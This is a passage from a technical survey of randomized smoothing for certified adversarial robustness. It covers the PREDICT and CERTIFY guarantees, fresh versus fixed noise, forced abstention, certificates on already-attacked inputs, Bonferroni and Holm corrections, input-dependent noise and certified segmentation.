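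The two guarantees also differ in what they assume about the attacker. In both, the attacker may know the network and choose any perturbation within the radius, but must not know the noise in advance. With sampled smoothing, the attacker may also choose the original input, because the guarantee holds for each input. ProxC requires the original inputs to come from the same source as the calibration set, so an attacker who controls which images are submitted could undermine its guarantee by submitting only the kinds on which the test errs most often. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* therefore proposes the method for tasks that can tolerate some false approvals, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

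## What the deployed, sampled predictor guarantees

Nobody can compute $g$ exactly for a deep network, so a deployed system takes a vote over a finite number of noisy copies of the input. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022), in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, object that the certified classifier "does not exist in practice". Near $g$'s decision boundary, the sampled version can return different classes for the same input on different calls. Users therefore need a second guarantee linking the sampled answers to those of $g$.

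### The PREDICT procedure

Cohen and colleagues provide this guarantee with a procedure called PREDICT. It runs $f$ on $n$ noisy copies of the input and takes the vote counts of the top two classes, $n_A$ and $n_B$. It then calculates the probability that $n_A+n_B$ tosses of a fair coin would split at least this unevenly. If that probability is at most $\alpha$, PREDICT returns the leading class, and otherwise it abstains. With two classes and $\alpha=0.001$, a class needs at least 67 of 100 votes to be returned, or 553 of 1,000.

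The test ignores votes for classes other than the top two, so a class can win without a majority. If the leader gets 40 of 100 votes and the runner-up gets 10, PREDICT returns the leader, while CERTIFY would abstain.

Proposition 1 in the same paper gives the guarantee. For any $f$ and $x$,

$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{PREDICT returns a class other than } g(x)\big) \le \alpha.$$

PREDICT returns a wrong class only when a class other than $g(x)$ leads the sample by enough to pass the test. A theorem by Hung and Fithian shows that when a wrong class leads, it passes with probability at most $\alpha$, so PREDICT errs with probability at most $\alpha$. When two classes are almost tied, the wrong one leads only about half the time, so the error rate is at most about $\alpha/2$.

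PREDICT can safely use the same votes to choose a class and to test it, because its two-sided test accounts for the chance that either of the top two classes is ahead by luck. CERTIFY needs a separate sample to guess the leading class.

Cohen and colleagues measured how often PREDICT abstains on ordinary ImageNet images, with $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$.

| Votes | Correct class | Wrong class | Abstained |
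|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| 10,000 | 69% | 30% | 1% |

(A sentence in their appendix gives 4% for 10,000 votes. That must be a slip, since the row adds up to 100% only with 1%, and the main text also gives 1%.)

Almost all the wrong classes in the table are mistakes by $g$ rather than sampling errors. PREDICT returned a different class from the one that led a reference sample of 100,000 votes on 0% of images, to the nearest percent. Going from 100 to 10,000 votes reduces abstentions by 11 percentage points, of which 4 become correct answers and 7 become wrong ones. It also raises the time per image from 0.15 to 15 seconds. Cohen and colleagues conclude that using only 100 votes loses little accuracy in practice.

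Whether an abstention counts as a failure depends on what an experiment measures. *Robust Privacy* (2026) reports abstentions when it measures certified radii, because hiding them would overstate the guarantee. When it measures resistance to attacks, it requires the classifier to always return a label, since an attack might otherwise fail only because the classifier abstained.

### From a certificate to an answer on a perturbed input

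Suppose CERTIFY has returned class A and radius $R$ for a clean input $x$, with failure probability $\alpha_1$. An attacker then submits $x+\delta$, where $\delta$ is shorter than $R$, and PREDICT handles it with failure probability $\alpha_2$. If the certificate is true, then $g(x+\delta)$ is A. If PREDICT also makes no error, it returns A or abstains. The system can return another class only if one of the two procedures fails, so

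$$\mathbb{P}\big(\text{CERTIFY returns A with } R > \|\delta\|_2, \text{ and PREDICT returns another class at } x+\delta\big) \le \alpha_1+\alpha_2.$$

With both set to 0.001, the bound is 0.2%. CERTIFY runs once for $x$, and a true certificate stays true for every later query, but PREDICT draws new votes for each query, so it has a new chance of error each time.

The worked example from the sampling section has $\sigma=0.25$, a lower bound of 0.989 on A's vote share and a certified radius of 0.572. At a distance of 0.5, the radius theorem guarantees A a share of only

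$$\Phi(2.290 - 0.5/0.25) = \Phi(0.290) \approx 0.614.$$

If the share really is that low and the other votes all go to B, PREDICT with 100 votes returns A about 15% of the time, abstains about 85% of the time, and returns B about once in a hundred million calls. A majority vote without the test would return B in slightly under 1% of calls, even though the input is well inside the certified radius, and PREDICT avoids most of these errors by abstaining.

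A deterministic certificate doesn't need this second step, because the verified network itself makes the predictions and always gives the same output for the same input.

### Forced abstention and a stricter radius

The combined guarantee permits PREDICT to abstain on every perturbed input, and Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker can exploit this. Inside the certified radius, the attacker can't make B overtake A, but may be able to push A's share down to just above one half. If the shares are close enough to a tie, PREDICT abstains in about 999 calls out of 1,000, however many votes it draws. For a content filter or a vehicle that needs a decision, abstaining may be as harmful as returning a wrong class.

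When Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers, measured accuracy rose with the number of votes because PREDICT abstained less often.

Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of their theorem could certify a radius within which A keeps a chosen margin over its rivals. The formula follows from the lower bound on A's share at distance $r$. Let $q$ be the smallest share at which PREDICT returns A with probability at least 99.9%. A's share stays at or above $q$ as long as

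$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\Big) \ge q, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad r \le \sigma\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(q)\big).$$

Setting $q$ to one half gives back the ordinary radius.

With 1,000 votes, A needs 553 to win, but a true share of 0.553 would reach that number only about half the time. The share has to be about 0.60, so that the expected count is roughly three standard deviations above 553. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.60)$ is about 0.255 before rounding the share, the radius in the worked example becomes

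$$0.25 \times (2.290 - 0.255) \approx 0.51.$$

The next table gives the same calculation for other numbers of votes. The certificate itself still comes from 100,000 votes in every row.

| Votes per prediction | Share of votes A must win | True share needed, $q$ | Radius with an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 67% | 0.80 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 55.3% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 10,000 | 51.7% | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 50.5% | 0.51 | 0.57 |

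Within the stricter radius, the system returns A on any one query with probability at least 99.8%, after allowing 0.1% for a false certificate. The reduction in radius is roughly $8\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many votes. It is the same for every input, so inputs with small certified radii lose the largest share of their radius. For example, if A has 55% of the votes, CERTIFY with 100,000 votes gives a radius of about 0.028 at $\sigma=0.25$, but PREDICT with 100 votes abstains about 99% of the time on that input even when it is unperturbed.

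Published certified accuracies use the ordinary radius, so a system that predicts from 100 votes may abstain at distances where its published certificate still holds.

### Why the noise has to be fresh

Proposition 1 treats the votes at $x+\delta$ as independent draws. This is correct only if the attacker chooses $\delta$ without knowing the noise that PREDICT will add. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* notes that the system draws new noise for each query, so it doesn't need one permanently secret seed. The noise must also be hard to predict, and *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) examines attacks on the random number generator.

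It's tempting to make the system repeatable by fixing the seed, so that every prediction uses the same 100 noise vectors $\varepsilon_1,\dots,\varepsilon_{100}$. The result is a new deterministic classifier,

$$h(x) = \text{the most common class among } f(x+\varepsilon_1),\dots,f(x+\varepsilon_{100}),$$

and the certificate for $g$ doesn't cover it. An attacker who knows the vectors has to fool $f$ on most of 100 known images, and can check each attempt exactly.

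The radius theorem can't limit such an attack. For any short perturbation $\delta$, there is an $f$ that returns B in tiny balls around the 100 points $x+\delta+\varepsilon_i$ and A everywhere else. Fresh noise almost never lands in these balls, so $g$ returns A everywhere and CERTIFY gives $x$ the largest radius its sample size permits. But at $x+\delta$, all 100 fixed votes are for B. If the developer had drawn the seed at random, Proposition 1 would still cover any one perturbation chosen beforehand, but not an attacker who searches through many perturbations after the seed is fixed.

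A trained network is unlikely to have errors in exactly those places. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues compared fixed and fresh noise on CIFAR-10 under a standard gradient-based attack in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023). The two versions had almost the same accuracy under attack once each prediction used about five noisy copies of the input. They conclude that smoothing's measured robustness comes from combining many predictions near the input, not from the randomness.

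They also found that fresh noise helps an attacker who needs only one error, because the attacker can keep submitting the same input. With fixed noise, every submission of that input gets the same label. With fresh noise, a classifier that labels an input correctly with probability $p$ does so $N$ times in a row with probability $p^N$. At a 1% error rate, 100 attempts produce at least one error with a probability of about 63%.

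Lucas and colleagues ran the base network on 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and split the votes into groups, treating each group as one prediction. With fresh noise, accuracy fell steadily as the attacker made more attempts, even with 100 votes per prediction, while with fixed noise it stayed constant. Their simulated predictor returned the most common class in each group and never abstained, so it made many errors that PREDICT's test would have caught.

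The problem remains with PREDICT, but it is much smaller. In a near-tie at the edge of the certified radius, PREDICT with 100 votes returns the wrong class in about 0.04% of calls. An attacker who submits that input 1,000 times has about a 35% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, but would also get about 999 abstentions, which a defender could notice. At a distance of 0.5 in the worked example, 1,000 attempts have about one chance in 100,000 of producing a wrong answer. Lowering $\alpha$ also helps. Reducing it from one in a thousand to one in a million raises the votes A needs only from 553 to about 578 out of 1,000.

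Fixing the random seed would stop errors from accumulating, but the only evidence that this is safe comes from tests against known attacks. Fixed noise therefore loses the certified guarantee that is the main reason for using smoothing.

Randomness can also hinder attackers who see only the returned class. They often locate the decision boundary by binary search, which gives scattered results if the classifier's output varies near the boundary. Maho and colleagues ran three such attacks on 200 ImageNet images, with up to 2,000 queries each. The attacks needed perturbations at least 30 times the certified radius, and they did worse when the classifier used fewer votes. These results provide little evidence about stronger attackers, who could use more queries to average out the randomness or work directly with a copy of the network.

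A guarantee still holds with a fixed set of noisy inputs if the proof is about that set. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) shows the network one vertical band of the image at a time and counts the votes over all positions. CIFAR-10 images have 32 positions, so this takes 32 runs of the network. With bands 4 pixels wide, a patch 5 pixels wide can touch at most 8 of them. The patch can switch each of those 8 votes from the leading class to a rival, which reduces the lead by two, so the prediction cannot change if the lead is more than 16 votes. This holds even if the attacker knows all 32 bands in advance, because the proof assumes the worst about every band that the patch touches.

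### Certifying the finite vote directly

The stricter radius starts from a certificate for $g$, but it is a guarantee about a finite vote. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar guarantee for predictors that return numbers instead of classes, such as one that predicts a car's future path. Its theorem gives a lower bound on the probability that an output computed from $N$ noisy draws stays within a chosen region, for every perturbation up to a given length.

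In the simplest version, the predictor collects $N$ outputs, discards a fixed fraction of the largest and smallest values, and averages the rest. If an output has several coordinates, it does this for each one. Suppose a single noisy output at $x$ falls in the region with probability $p$. At distance $r$ from $x$, that probability is at least $\underline{p}$, given by the same formula as the lower bound on a vote share.

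If the region is a box and at most as many outputs fall outside it as the predictor discards at each end, the average of the remaining outputs must lie inside. The number of outputs inside is binomial with success probability at least $\underline{p}$, which gives the bound.

For example, let $N=100$, $p=0.99$ and $r=\sigma/2$. Then $\underline{p}$ is about 0.966. If the predictor discards 10 values at each end, its output stays in the box with probability above 99.9%. If it discards none, a single extreme output could pull the average out of the box, and the probability that all 100 outputs fall inside may be as low as 3%.

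Figueiredo and colleagues contribute a method for predictors that have several plausible outcomes. For example, another car at a junction might turn now or wait, and the average of the two paths might be one that no driver would take. The method groups similar outputs, averages within each group, and returns one group's average at random, with larger groups more likely to be chosen. The bound must therefore account for perturbations that move outputs from one group to another.

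The resulting guarantee applies to the program that produces the answer rather than to an idealized classifier. It is still a probability for each query and still requires fresh noise. In practice, $p$ is estimated from samples, and the estimate has its own failure probability.

### When the received input is already under attack

Combining CERTIFY and PREDICT as above requires a certificate for the clean input. A researcher with a test set has clean inputs, but a deployed system receives whatever someone submits. If the system runs CERTIFY on a submission, the certificate covers the region around an input that an attacker may already have modified.

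Cullen and colleagues base their case against certificates as a security measure on this point. If the system's class is correct, the nearest input with a different class may be an adversarial example. If an attack has already changed the class, that neighbour may be the original input. A user therefore can't tell from a certificate whether someone has attacked the input. Adversarial examples may tend to have smaller radii because they often lie near a boundary, but Cullen and colleagues regard this as a rule of thumb without theoretical support. In their view, the only reliable signal a user can act on is the absence of a certificate.

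They also argue that certificates can help attackers. An attacker who sees a radius of 0.572 can skip shorter perturbations, so they recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This restriction matters most when the attacker can't compute the certificate, which anyone with a copy of the network can do by running CERTIFY.

Cullen and colleagues warn that the word "guarantee" may lead users to neglect other safeguards, and they call the likely result "security theater". This is their answer to the argument that partial protection is better than none. It is a prediction about how people will behave, and they do not measure that behavior in their paper.

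There is also a mathematical reply, which *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* sets out. Suppose the attacker can move an input by at most $r$, and the system accepts a received input $\tilde{x}$ only if its certified radius is greater than $r$. The clean input $x$ is within $r$ of $\tilde{x}$, so it lies inside the certified ball. If the certificate is true, then

$$g(x) = g(\tilde{x}).$$

The system doesn't need to locate $x$ or detect whether an attack took place. With a sampled certificate, it accepts a class other than $g(x)$ with probability at most $\alpha$ per query. CERTIFY returns the class itself, so there is no PREDICT error to add.

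For example, suppose a linear classifier has its boundary at zero, and a clean input lies 0.3 from it on A's side. An attacker moves the input by 0.5, to a point 0.2 inside B's region. The received input then has a valid certificate for B with radius 0.2, which Cullen and colleagues warn can happen. But a system that expects perturbations of up to 0.5 requires a radius above 0.5, so it rejects the input. Because a positive radius alone proves little, the user has to choose $r$ before seeing the input and compare the certified radius with $r$.

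Some attacks can't be reversed by the same kind of edit. If an attacker can insert up to five words into a text, the system has to certify the received text against deleting up to five words, because deleting the inserted words recovers the original.

The reply doesn't answer two of the objections. First, if $g$ misclassifies the clean image, the certificate applies to the wrong class. Second, Cullen and colleagues accept that an attack within the certified distance and norm can't change the class, but they doubt that real attackers will stay within those limits. For example, changing every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image by three grey levels exceeds the $\ell_2$ radius of 0.572.

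All of this applies to deterministic certificates too. A complete verifier can correctly prove that a network is stable around an attacked image it misclassifies. Its certificate for the received input also guarantees that the network gives the clean input the same answer, subject to the same limits on norm and distance. The two kinds of certificate differ only in the function they certify and their probability of failure.

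Forced refusals also affect both kinds of certificate. Moving a clean input with radius $R$ by $r$ can reduce its radius to $R-r$, whether that is the exact smoothing radius, the Lipschitz radius or the true distance that a complete verifier checks. The received input is therefore sure to pass the test only if $R-r > r$, or $R > 2r$. In the worked example, an attacker with a budget above 0.286 might be able to force a refusal.

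Some Lipschitz networks are also designed to abstain on some inputs. Cullen and colleagues describe global robustness, which requires any two inputs within a distance $\varepsilon$ of each other to get the same class unless the network abstains on at least one of them. This creates a band of abstention between neighbouring classes, and an attacker can push an input into that band without drawing any noise samples.

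## Combining certificates across many inputs

A certificate from CERTIFY covers one input, but people usually rely on many certificates at once. Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY on 500 ImageNet images at $\sigma=0.25$ and $\alpha=0.001$, and 49% of them, or about 245, got the correct class and a radius above 0.5. A reader might conclude that all 245 certificates are true, that $g$ is correct and robust at this radius on about 49% of the 500 images, or that it is correct and robust on about 49% of future images. These claims have different margins of error.

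### Making every certificate true at once

Let $F_i$ be the event that the certificate for input $i$ is false. For $m$ inputs,

$$\mathbb{P}(F_1 \text{ or } F_2 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } F_m) \ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^m \mathbb{P}(F_i) \ \le\ m\alpha.$$

Adding the probabilities counts a run with several false certificates more than once, so the sum can be too high but never too low. This is the union bound, which also gave $\alpha_1+\alpha_2$ for a certificate and a prediction together. For 500 images at $\alpha=0.001$, the chance that at least one certificate is false is at most 50%. For the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set, $m\alpha$ is 10, so the bound gives no guarantee.

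The remedy, called the Bonferroni correction, is to give each input a smaller failure probability, $\alpha/m$. To make all 10,000 certificates true with probability 99.9%, the program runs CERTIFY with a failure probability of $10^{-7}$ per input. In the worked example with 99,000 votes out of 100,000, this reduces the radius from 0.572 to 0.566, or about 1%. The reduction is small because dividing the failure probability by 10,000 moves the bound only from about 3.1 to 5.2 standard deviations below the observed share.

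Unanimous votes lose more, with their ceiling falling from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.60\sigma$, or from 0.95 to 0.90 at $\sigma=0.25$. The ceiling depends on $\log(1/\alpha)/n$, so drawing 7/3 times as many votes, about 233,000, restores it. With 100 votes per input, the same correction cuts the ceiling from $1.50\sigma$ to $1.04\sigma$.

The union bound holds even if the certificates depend on one another. A program may therefore use one set of noise vectors for every test image, provided that nobody chose the images after seeing the noise. Independent noise would permit a failure probability per input of $1-(1-0.001)^{1/10{,}000} \approx 1.0005\times10^{-7}$, which is negligibly larger than the union bound's $10^{-7}$. Delattre and colleagues also use the union bound within a single certificate, where the vote counts of different classes depend on each other. If each certificate needs four bounds,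 10,000 inputs need 40,000 bounds, and each gets a failure probability of $2.5\times10^{-8}$.

Deterministic certificates need no such budget. If a sound verifier proves 10,000 statements about a network, all 10,000 are true. The same holds for exactly computed smoothing certificates.

### A lower bound on certified accuracy

Someone who only wants to know the certified accuracy can tolerate a few false certificates if their number is bounded, and Cohen and colleagues' Theorem 6 provides such a bound.

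For a fixed radius $r$, let $m_{\text{good}}$ be the number of test images on which $g$ is correct and robust within $r$, and let $m_{\text{bad}}$ be the number of other images. CERTIFY reports the correct class and a radius above $r$ for $Y$ images. At most $m_{\text{good}}$ of these reports are true. The $Y_{\text{bad}}$ false reports come from the $m_{\text{bad}}$ images, each of which produces one with probability at most $\alpha$.

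On average, $Y_{\text{bad}}$ is therefore at most $\alpha m_{\text{bad}}$. Bernstein's inequality limits how far a sum of independent variables can exceed its average, using their variance, which is at most $v=\alpha(1-\alpha)$ per image here. Let $\rho$ be the allowed chance that this limit fails, and let $\ell=\ln(1/\rho)$. With probability at least $1-\rho$,

$$Y_{\text{bad}} \le \alpha m_{\text{bad}} + \sqrt{2v\ell\, m_{\text{bad}}} + \tfrac{\ell}{3}.$$

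We know that $m_{\text{good}} \ge Y - Y_{\text{bad}}$. Replacing $m_{\text{bad}}$ by $m-m_{\text{good}}$ in the first term and by the larger number $m$ under the root, then solving for $m_{\text{good}}$, gives the theorem:

$$\frac{m_{\text{good}}}{m} \ \ge\ \frac{Y/m - \alpha - \sqrt{2v\ell/m} - \ell/(3m)}{1-\alpha}.$$

For the 500 ImageNet images, with $\alpha=\rho=0.001$ and $Y/m=0.49$, the three deductions are 0.10, 0.53 and 0.46 percentage points. That leaves 47.91%, or 239.6 images, so $g$ is correct and robust on at least 240 images (48%). An exact binomial calculation raises this to at least 241, because the probability of more than four false reports among 500 images is about 0.02%.

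Cohen and colleagues applied the correction with these settings and found that the corrected and uncorrected curves almost overlapped, so they reported the uncorrected figure, the approximate certified accuracy. On the 10,000 images of CIFAR-10, the correction is about 0.2 points.

Theorem 6 holds for one radius chosen in advance, but papers usually plot a curve over many radii. Limiting the total number of false certificates among all $m$ images covers the whole curve. If CERTIFY reports an image at any radius where $g$ isn't correct and robust, that image's certificate is false, so the same limit applies at every radius simultaneously. For 500 images, Bernstein's inequality limits the total to five with the same $\rho$, which again leaves 240 images at a radius of 0.5.

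Unlike the union bound, this theorem requires independent noise for each image. If a test set consists of 500 near-copies of one image and the program uses the same noise vectors for all of them, the certificates are either nearly all true or nearly all false. The average number of false certificates is still at most 0.5, but all 500 could be false in one run out of 1,000. A researcher who wants to reuse noise can instead run CERTIFY at $\alpha = 2\times10^{-6}$ per image. All 500 certificates are then true with probability at least 99.9%, so the reported accuracy needs no correction, but the certified radius for each image is slightly smaller.

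### From the test set to future images

The 48% applies to those 500 images, and another 500 would give a different figure. If the images are a random sample from the source of future images, the usual 95% margin of error for a share of 49% is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.49\times0.51}{500}} \approx 4.4 \text{ percentage points}.$$

This is more than four times the correction in Theorem 6. With 10,000 test images, it would be about one point, which is still several times larger than the correction for false certificates.

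Both errors can go into one calculation. Let $\pi$ be the share of future images on which $g$ is correct and robust at $r$, and let $q$ be the probability that CERTIFY reports a random future image as such. True reports contribute at most $\pi$ to $q$ and false ones at most $\alpha(1-\pi)$, so

$$\pi \ \ge\ \frac{q-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

The Clopper-Pearson method gives a lower bound on $q$ of about 44.5% for 245 reports in 500, with 97.5% confidence. Substituting this for $q$ gives a lower bound on $\pi$ that is less than 0.1 percentage points smaller, because it allows for false certificates. The calculation requires independent images and separate noise for each one.

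If a deterministic verifier proves 245 of 500 images robust, the estimated rate for future images has the same 4.4-point margin of error. The only difference is that this estimate doesn't need the small correction for false certificates. For either kind of certificate, the result is an average over future images, like the marginal guarantees discussed earlier, and it no longer applies if the source of the images changes.

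### How many issued certificates may be false

At a large radius, few inputs are robust, and false certificates can then make up a noticeable share of those that CERTIFY issues. Let $s$ be the share of inputs that are robust at radius $r$, and suppose that CERTIFY certifies all of them. The remaining inputs can add false certificates for up to $(1-s)\alpha$ of all inputs, so the false share among the issued certificates can reach about

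$$\frac{(1-s)\alpha}{s+(1-s)\alpha}.$$

| Inputs robust at $r$ | Largest false share at $\alpha=0.001$ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 0.9% |
| 2% | 4.7% |
| 0.1% | 50% |

For example, if 2% of 100,000 inputs are robust and CERTIFY certifies all of those, it would issue 2,000 true certificates and, on average, up to 98 false ones. If it certified only half of the robust inputs, as many as 8.9% of its certificates could be false. The same effect occurs in medical screening, where a test with a low error rate produces many false alarms if the disease is rare.

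The figures in the table would require every non-robust input to have an error rate of $\alpha$. An input comes close to this rate only if its vote share is almost exactly the share needed for radius $r$. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$, $r=0.5$ and a linear classifier has a true radius of 0.49 at some input. CERTIFY with 100,000 votes would report a radius above 0.5 there less than once in ten trillion runs. The 4.7% figure would require all of the non-robust inputs, 98% of the total, to have true radii just below the required radius. Real test images have widely spread radii, so the actual figure is usually far lower.

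A user who can't rule out the worst case can lower $\alpha$. Lowering it to $10^{-6}$ reduces the 4.7% to 0.005% and shrinks the radius in the worked example by less than 1%. The user can also quickly check the share of false certificates using the number of certificates observed. At $\sigma=1$ and a radius of 3, Cohen and colleagues certified 12% of their 500 images, or about 60. The other 440 would produce at most 0.44 false certificates on average, about 0.7% of 60.

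### Choosing after seeing the results

These calculations assume that CERTIFY runs once per input, with settings chosen in advance. Running it repeatedly and keeping the largest radius can raise the failure probability, just as restarting after an abstention does. The user can avoid this by choosing the number of attempts beforehand and dividing $\alpha$ among them.

A user of deterministic verification can run any number of methods on the same network and keep the largest radius proved, because every proved radius is valid. For example, if interval bounds prove a radius of 0.1 and branch and bound proves 0.3, both results are true and the user can keep 0.3.

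Choosing the noise level after seeing the results raises a further problem, because each noise level defines a different smoothed classifier. Cohen and colleagues' summary table lists the best noise level separately for each radius. Their ImageNet results for each classifier look like this:

| Noise level | Accuracy without attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma=0.25$ | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% |
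| $\sigma=0.5$ | 57% | 46% | 37% | 0% |
| $\sigma=1$ | 44% | 38% | 33% | 12% |
| Best in each column | 67% | 49% | 37% | 12% |

No single classifier achieves all the results in the bottom row, which shows what the method can achieve at each radius. Someone who deploys the version with $\sigma=1$ to get 12% at a radius of 3 must also accept 44% accuracy on unaltered images. To see how one classifier performs across radii, a user has to read along one of the other rows.

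If a developer uses test results to pick one of the three classifiers for deployment, the selection also slightly inflates its reported accuracy. For the claim about the 500 test images, dividing $\rho$ by three is enough to make Theorem 6 hold for all three classifiers together. In the example, this still guarantees 240 images. The sampling error is larger for the claim about future images, and the simplest solution there is to choose the noise level on one set of images and measure accuracy on another.

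A developer might also certify each image at all three noise levels and keep the largest radius. Dividing $\alpha$ by three would make all these certificates true with the intended probability, but they would still describe three different classifiers. A certificate for the classifier with $\sigma=1$ doesn't show what the classifier with $\sigma=0.25$ returns.

### A separate noise level for each input

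Some researchers have tried to turn this into a single classifier by making the noise level a function of the input, $\sigma(x)$. Low noise preserves accuracy near a decision boundary, while high noise permits larger radii far from it. But the radius theorem assumes the same noise level at $x$ and $x+\delta$, and this classifier may use different levels at the two points.

In high dimensions, even a small difference in noise width matters. On a CIFAR-10 image, lowering $\sigma$ by 5%, from 0.25 to 0.2375, shortens the typical noise vector from about 13.9 to about 13.2. Because the length hardly varies between draws, the two noise distributions concentrate in thin shells that hardly overlap.

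Suppose a base network returns B within distance 13.31 of an image $x$ and A everywhere else. With $\sigma=0.25$ at $x$, A gets 99.9% of the votes, and the ordinary formula gives a radius of 0.77. If the system uses $\sigma=0.2375$ at an input right next to $x$, about 81% of the noisy copies of that input fall within 13.31 of $x$, so the system returns B. The certificate at $x$ is therefore false for an arbitrarily small perturbation, and drawing more votes would not have helped.

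*Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* shows that whenever the two noise levels differ, the worst-case region for B is a ball or the outside of a ball instead of a half-space. It also derives how far apart the levels can be before no certificate is possible. If A has a vote share of 99.9% at the certified input, a neighbour's noise level must be at least 90.8% of the input's own level on MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), 95.3% on CIFAR-10 and 99.4% on ImageNet. These minimums apply to a neighbour at any distance, and certifying a useful radius requires the levels to be closer still.

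The paper concludes that several earlier methods, which optimized $\sigma$ for each test image and then used the ordinary formula, have no valid guarantee and that their results are not trustworthy. One of the groups behind these methods later acknowledged the problem and revised its method to resemble an earlier proposal, which divides the input space into regions and keeps $\sigma$ constant within each. In such a scheme, the ordinary theorem applies only up to the region's border.

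A smoothly varying noise level can also give valid certificates if it changes slowly enough. The paper requires a constant $c$ such that

$$|\ln\sigma(x_0) - \ln\sigma(x_1)| \ \le\ c\,\|x_0-x_1\|_2$$

for all pairs of inputs. This limits the noise level at distance $R$ to between $\sigma(x_0)e^{-cR}$ and $\sigma(x_0)e^{cR}$. The two extremes are the worst cases, so the program only has to check that B stays below half the votes at both. It certifies the largest radius up to which this holds.

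The experiments used $c=0.01$ and $0.02$, so the noise level could change by at most about 1% or 2% over a distance of 1. Each input's noise level depended on its average distance to the 20 nearest training images. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, this gave better certified accuracy than constant noise at base levels of 0.12 and 0.25, and generally worse at 0.5. The main improvement was that certified accuracy fell more gradually near the radius ceiling. Accuracy on unaltered images didn't change significantly. The method didn't work on ImageNet because of numerical problems in evaluating the formulas.

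### An endless stream of queries

A test set has a fixed size, but a deployed system may issue certificates indefinitely. At a constant $\alpha=0.001$, a million queries can produce up to 1,000 false certificates on average. An operator who only needs a low error rate may accept this. An operator who wants every certificate ever issued to be true, with 99.9% probability, can't divide $\alpha$ by the number of queries, because that number is unknown.

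Instead, the failure probability can decline from one query to the next. If query $t$ gets

$$\alpha_t = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)},$$

the total over infinitely many queries is exactly $\alpha$. The first query gets half of the budget, and the millionth gets about $10^{-15}$. This sounds prohibitive, but 99,000 votes out of 100,000 would still certify a radius of 0.559 at the millionth query, which is only 2.4% below the original 0.572. The ceiling falls by more, from $3.81\sigma$ to $3.39\sigma$.

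Users may choose each query after seeing the earlier certificates, and an attacker will probably do so. This doesn't affect the total if the program draws new noise for each query, because CERTIFY's guarantee holds for any input fixed before the noise is drawn. Reusing noise was harmless on a fixed test set, but it would break the guarantee here, for the same reason that PREDICT needs fresh noise.

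If the system also answers queries with PREDICT, the operator has to include those calls in the budget. A deterministic verifier can serve any number of queries, including ones chosen by an attacker, without such a schedule.

### Many predictions from one image

A single input can also require many certificates. In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel of an image. Images in Cityscapes, a standard dataset of street scenes, are 1,024 by 2,048 pixels, so certifying one image means certifying about 2.1 million predictions.

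Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing*, first consider two direct approaches. One treats the whole segmentation as a single class, so two noisy copies agree only if they agree on every pixel. Even if each pixel changed class in only one copy out of 100,000, an average copy would contain about 21 changed pixels, and no complete segmentation would have a majority. The other certifies each pixel separately and takes the smallest radius, so one unstable pixel makes certification fail for the whole image.

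Their method, SegCertify, fixes a threshold $\tau$ of at least one half. It returns a class for a pixel only if it can conclude from the votes that the class has a share above $\tau$, and otherwise abstains on that pixel. All the returned pixels have the same certified radius, $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$, which is 0.17 for $\sigma=0.25$ and $\tau=0.75$. Like CERTIFY, SegCertify uses one sample to pick the candidate classes and a second to test them.

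For each pixel, the test computes a p-value, the probability that a class with a share of exactly $\tau$ would get at least as many votes as the candidate did. Accepting every pixel with a p-value of at most 0.001 could produce about 2,100 errors per image. The Bonferroni correction lowers the limit for each pixel to $0.001/2{,}097{,}152$, or about $4.8\times10^{-10}$, so that there is a 99.9% probability that all the returned pixels are correct. The correction doesn't require the tests to be independent, so all pixels can share the same noisy images.

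The Holm-Bonferroni method gives the same guarantee and accepts more pixels. It sorts the $N$ p-values and compares the smallest with $\alpha/N$, the next with $\alpha/(N-1)$, and so on, until one fails. For example, if four pixels have p-values 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0004 and 0.02, and $\alpha=0.001$, Bonferroni compares each with 0.00025 and accepts only one. Holm compares them in turn with 0.00025, 0.00033, 0.0005 and 0.001, and accepts three.

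The looser limits still keep the probability of wrongly accepting any pixel to at most $\alpha$. Suppose $N_0$ of the pixels are bad, meaning that their share is at most $\tau$ and accepting them would be an error. Before the method accepts its first bad pixel, it can have accepted at most the $N-N_0$ good ones, so its limit at that point is at most $\alpha/N_0$. It can therefore accept a bad pixel only if at least one bad pixel has a p-value of at most $\alpha/N_0$. By the union bound, the probability of this is at most $\alpha$.

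A user may also tolerate a small number of false pixels. If each pixel's probability of being false is limited to $k\alpha/N$, the average number of false pixels is at most $k\alpha$, so the probability of $k$ or more is at most $\alpha$. Fischer and colleagues describe a Holm-like refinement. The next table shows how many votes out of 100 a pixel needs under each rule with $\tau=0.75$ on a Cityscapes image.

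| Rule | Limit on the p-value | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | $10^{-3}$ | 89 |
| Bonferroni | $4.8\times10^{-10}$ | 98 |
| Holm, after 78% of pixels have passed | $2.2\times10^{-9}$ | 97 |
| Fewer than 2,098 false pixels (0.1%) | $10^{-6}$ | 94 |

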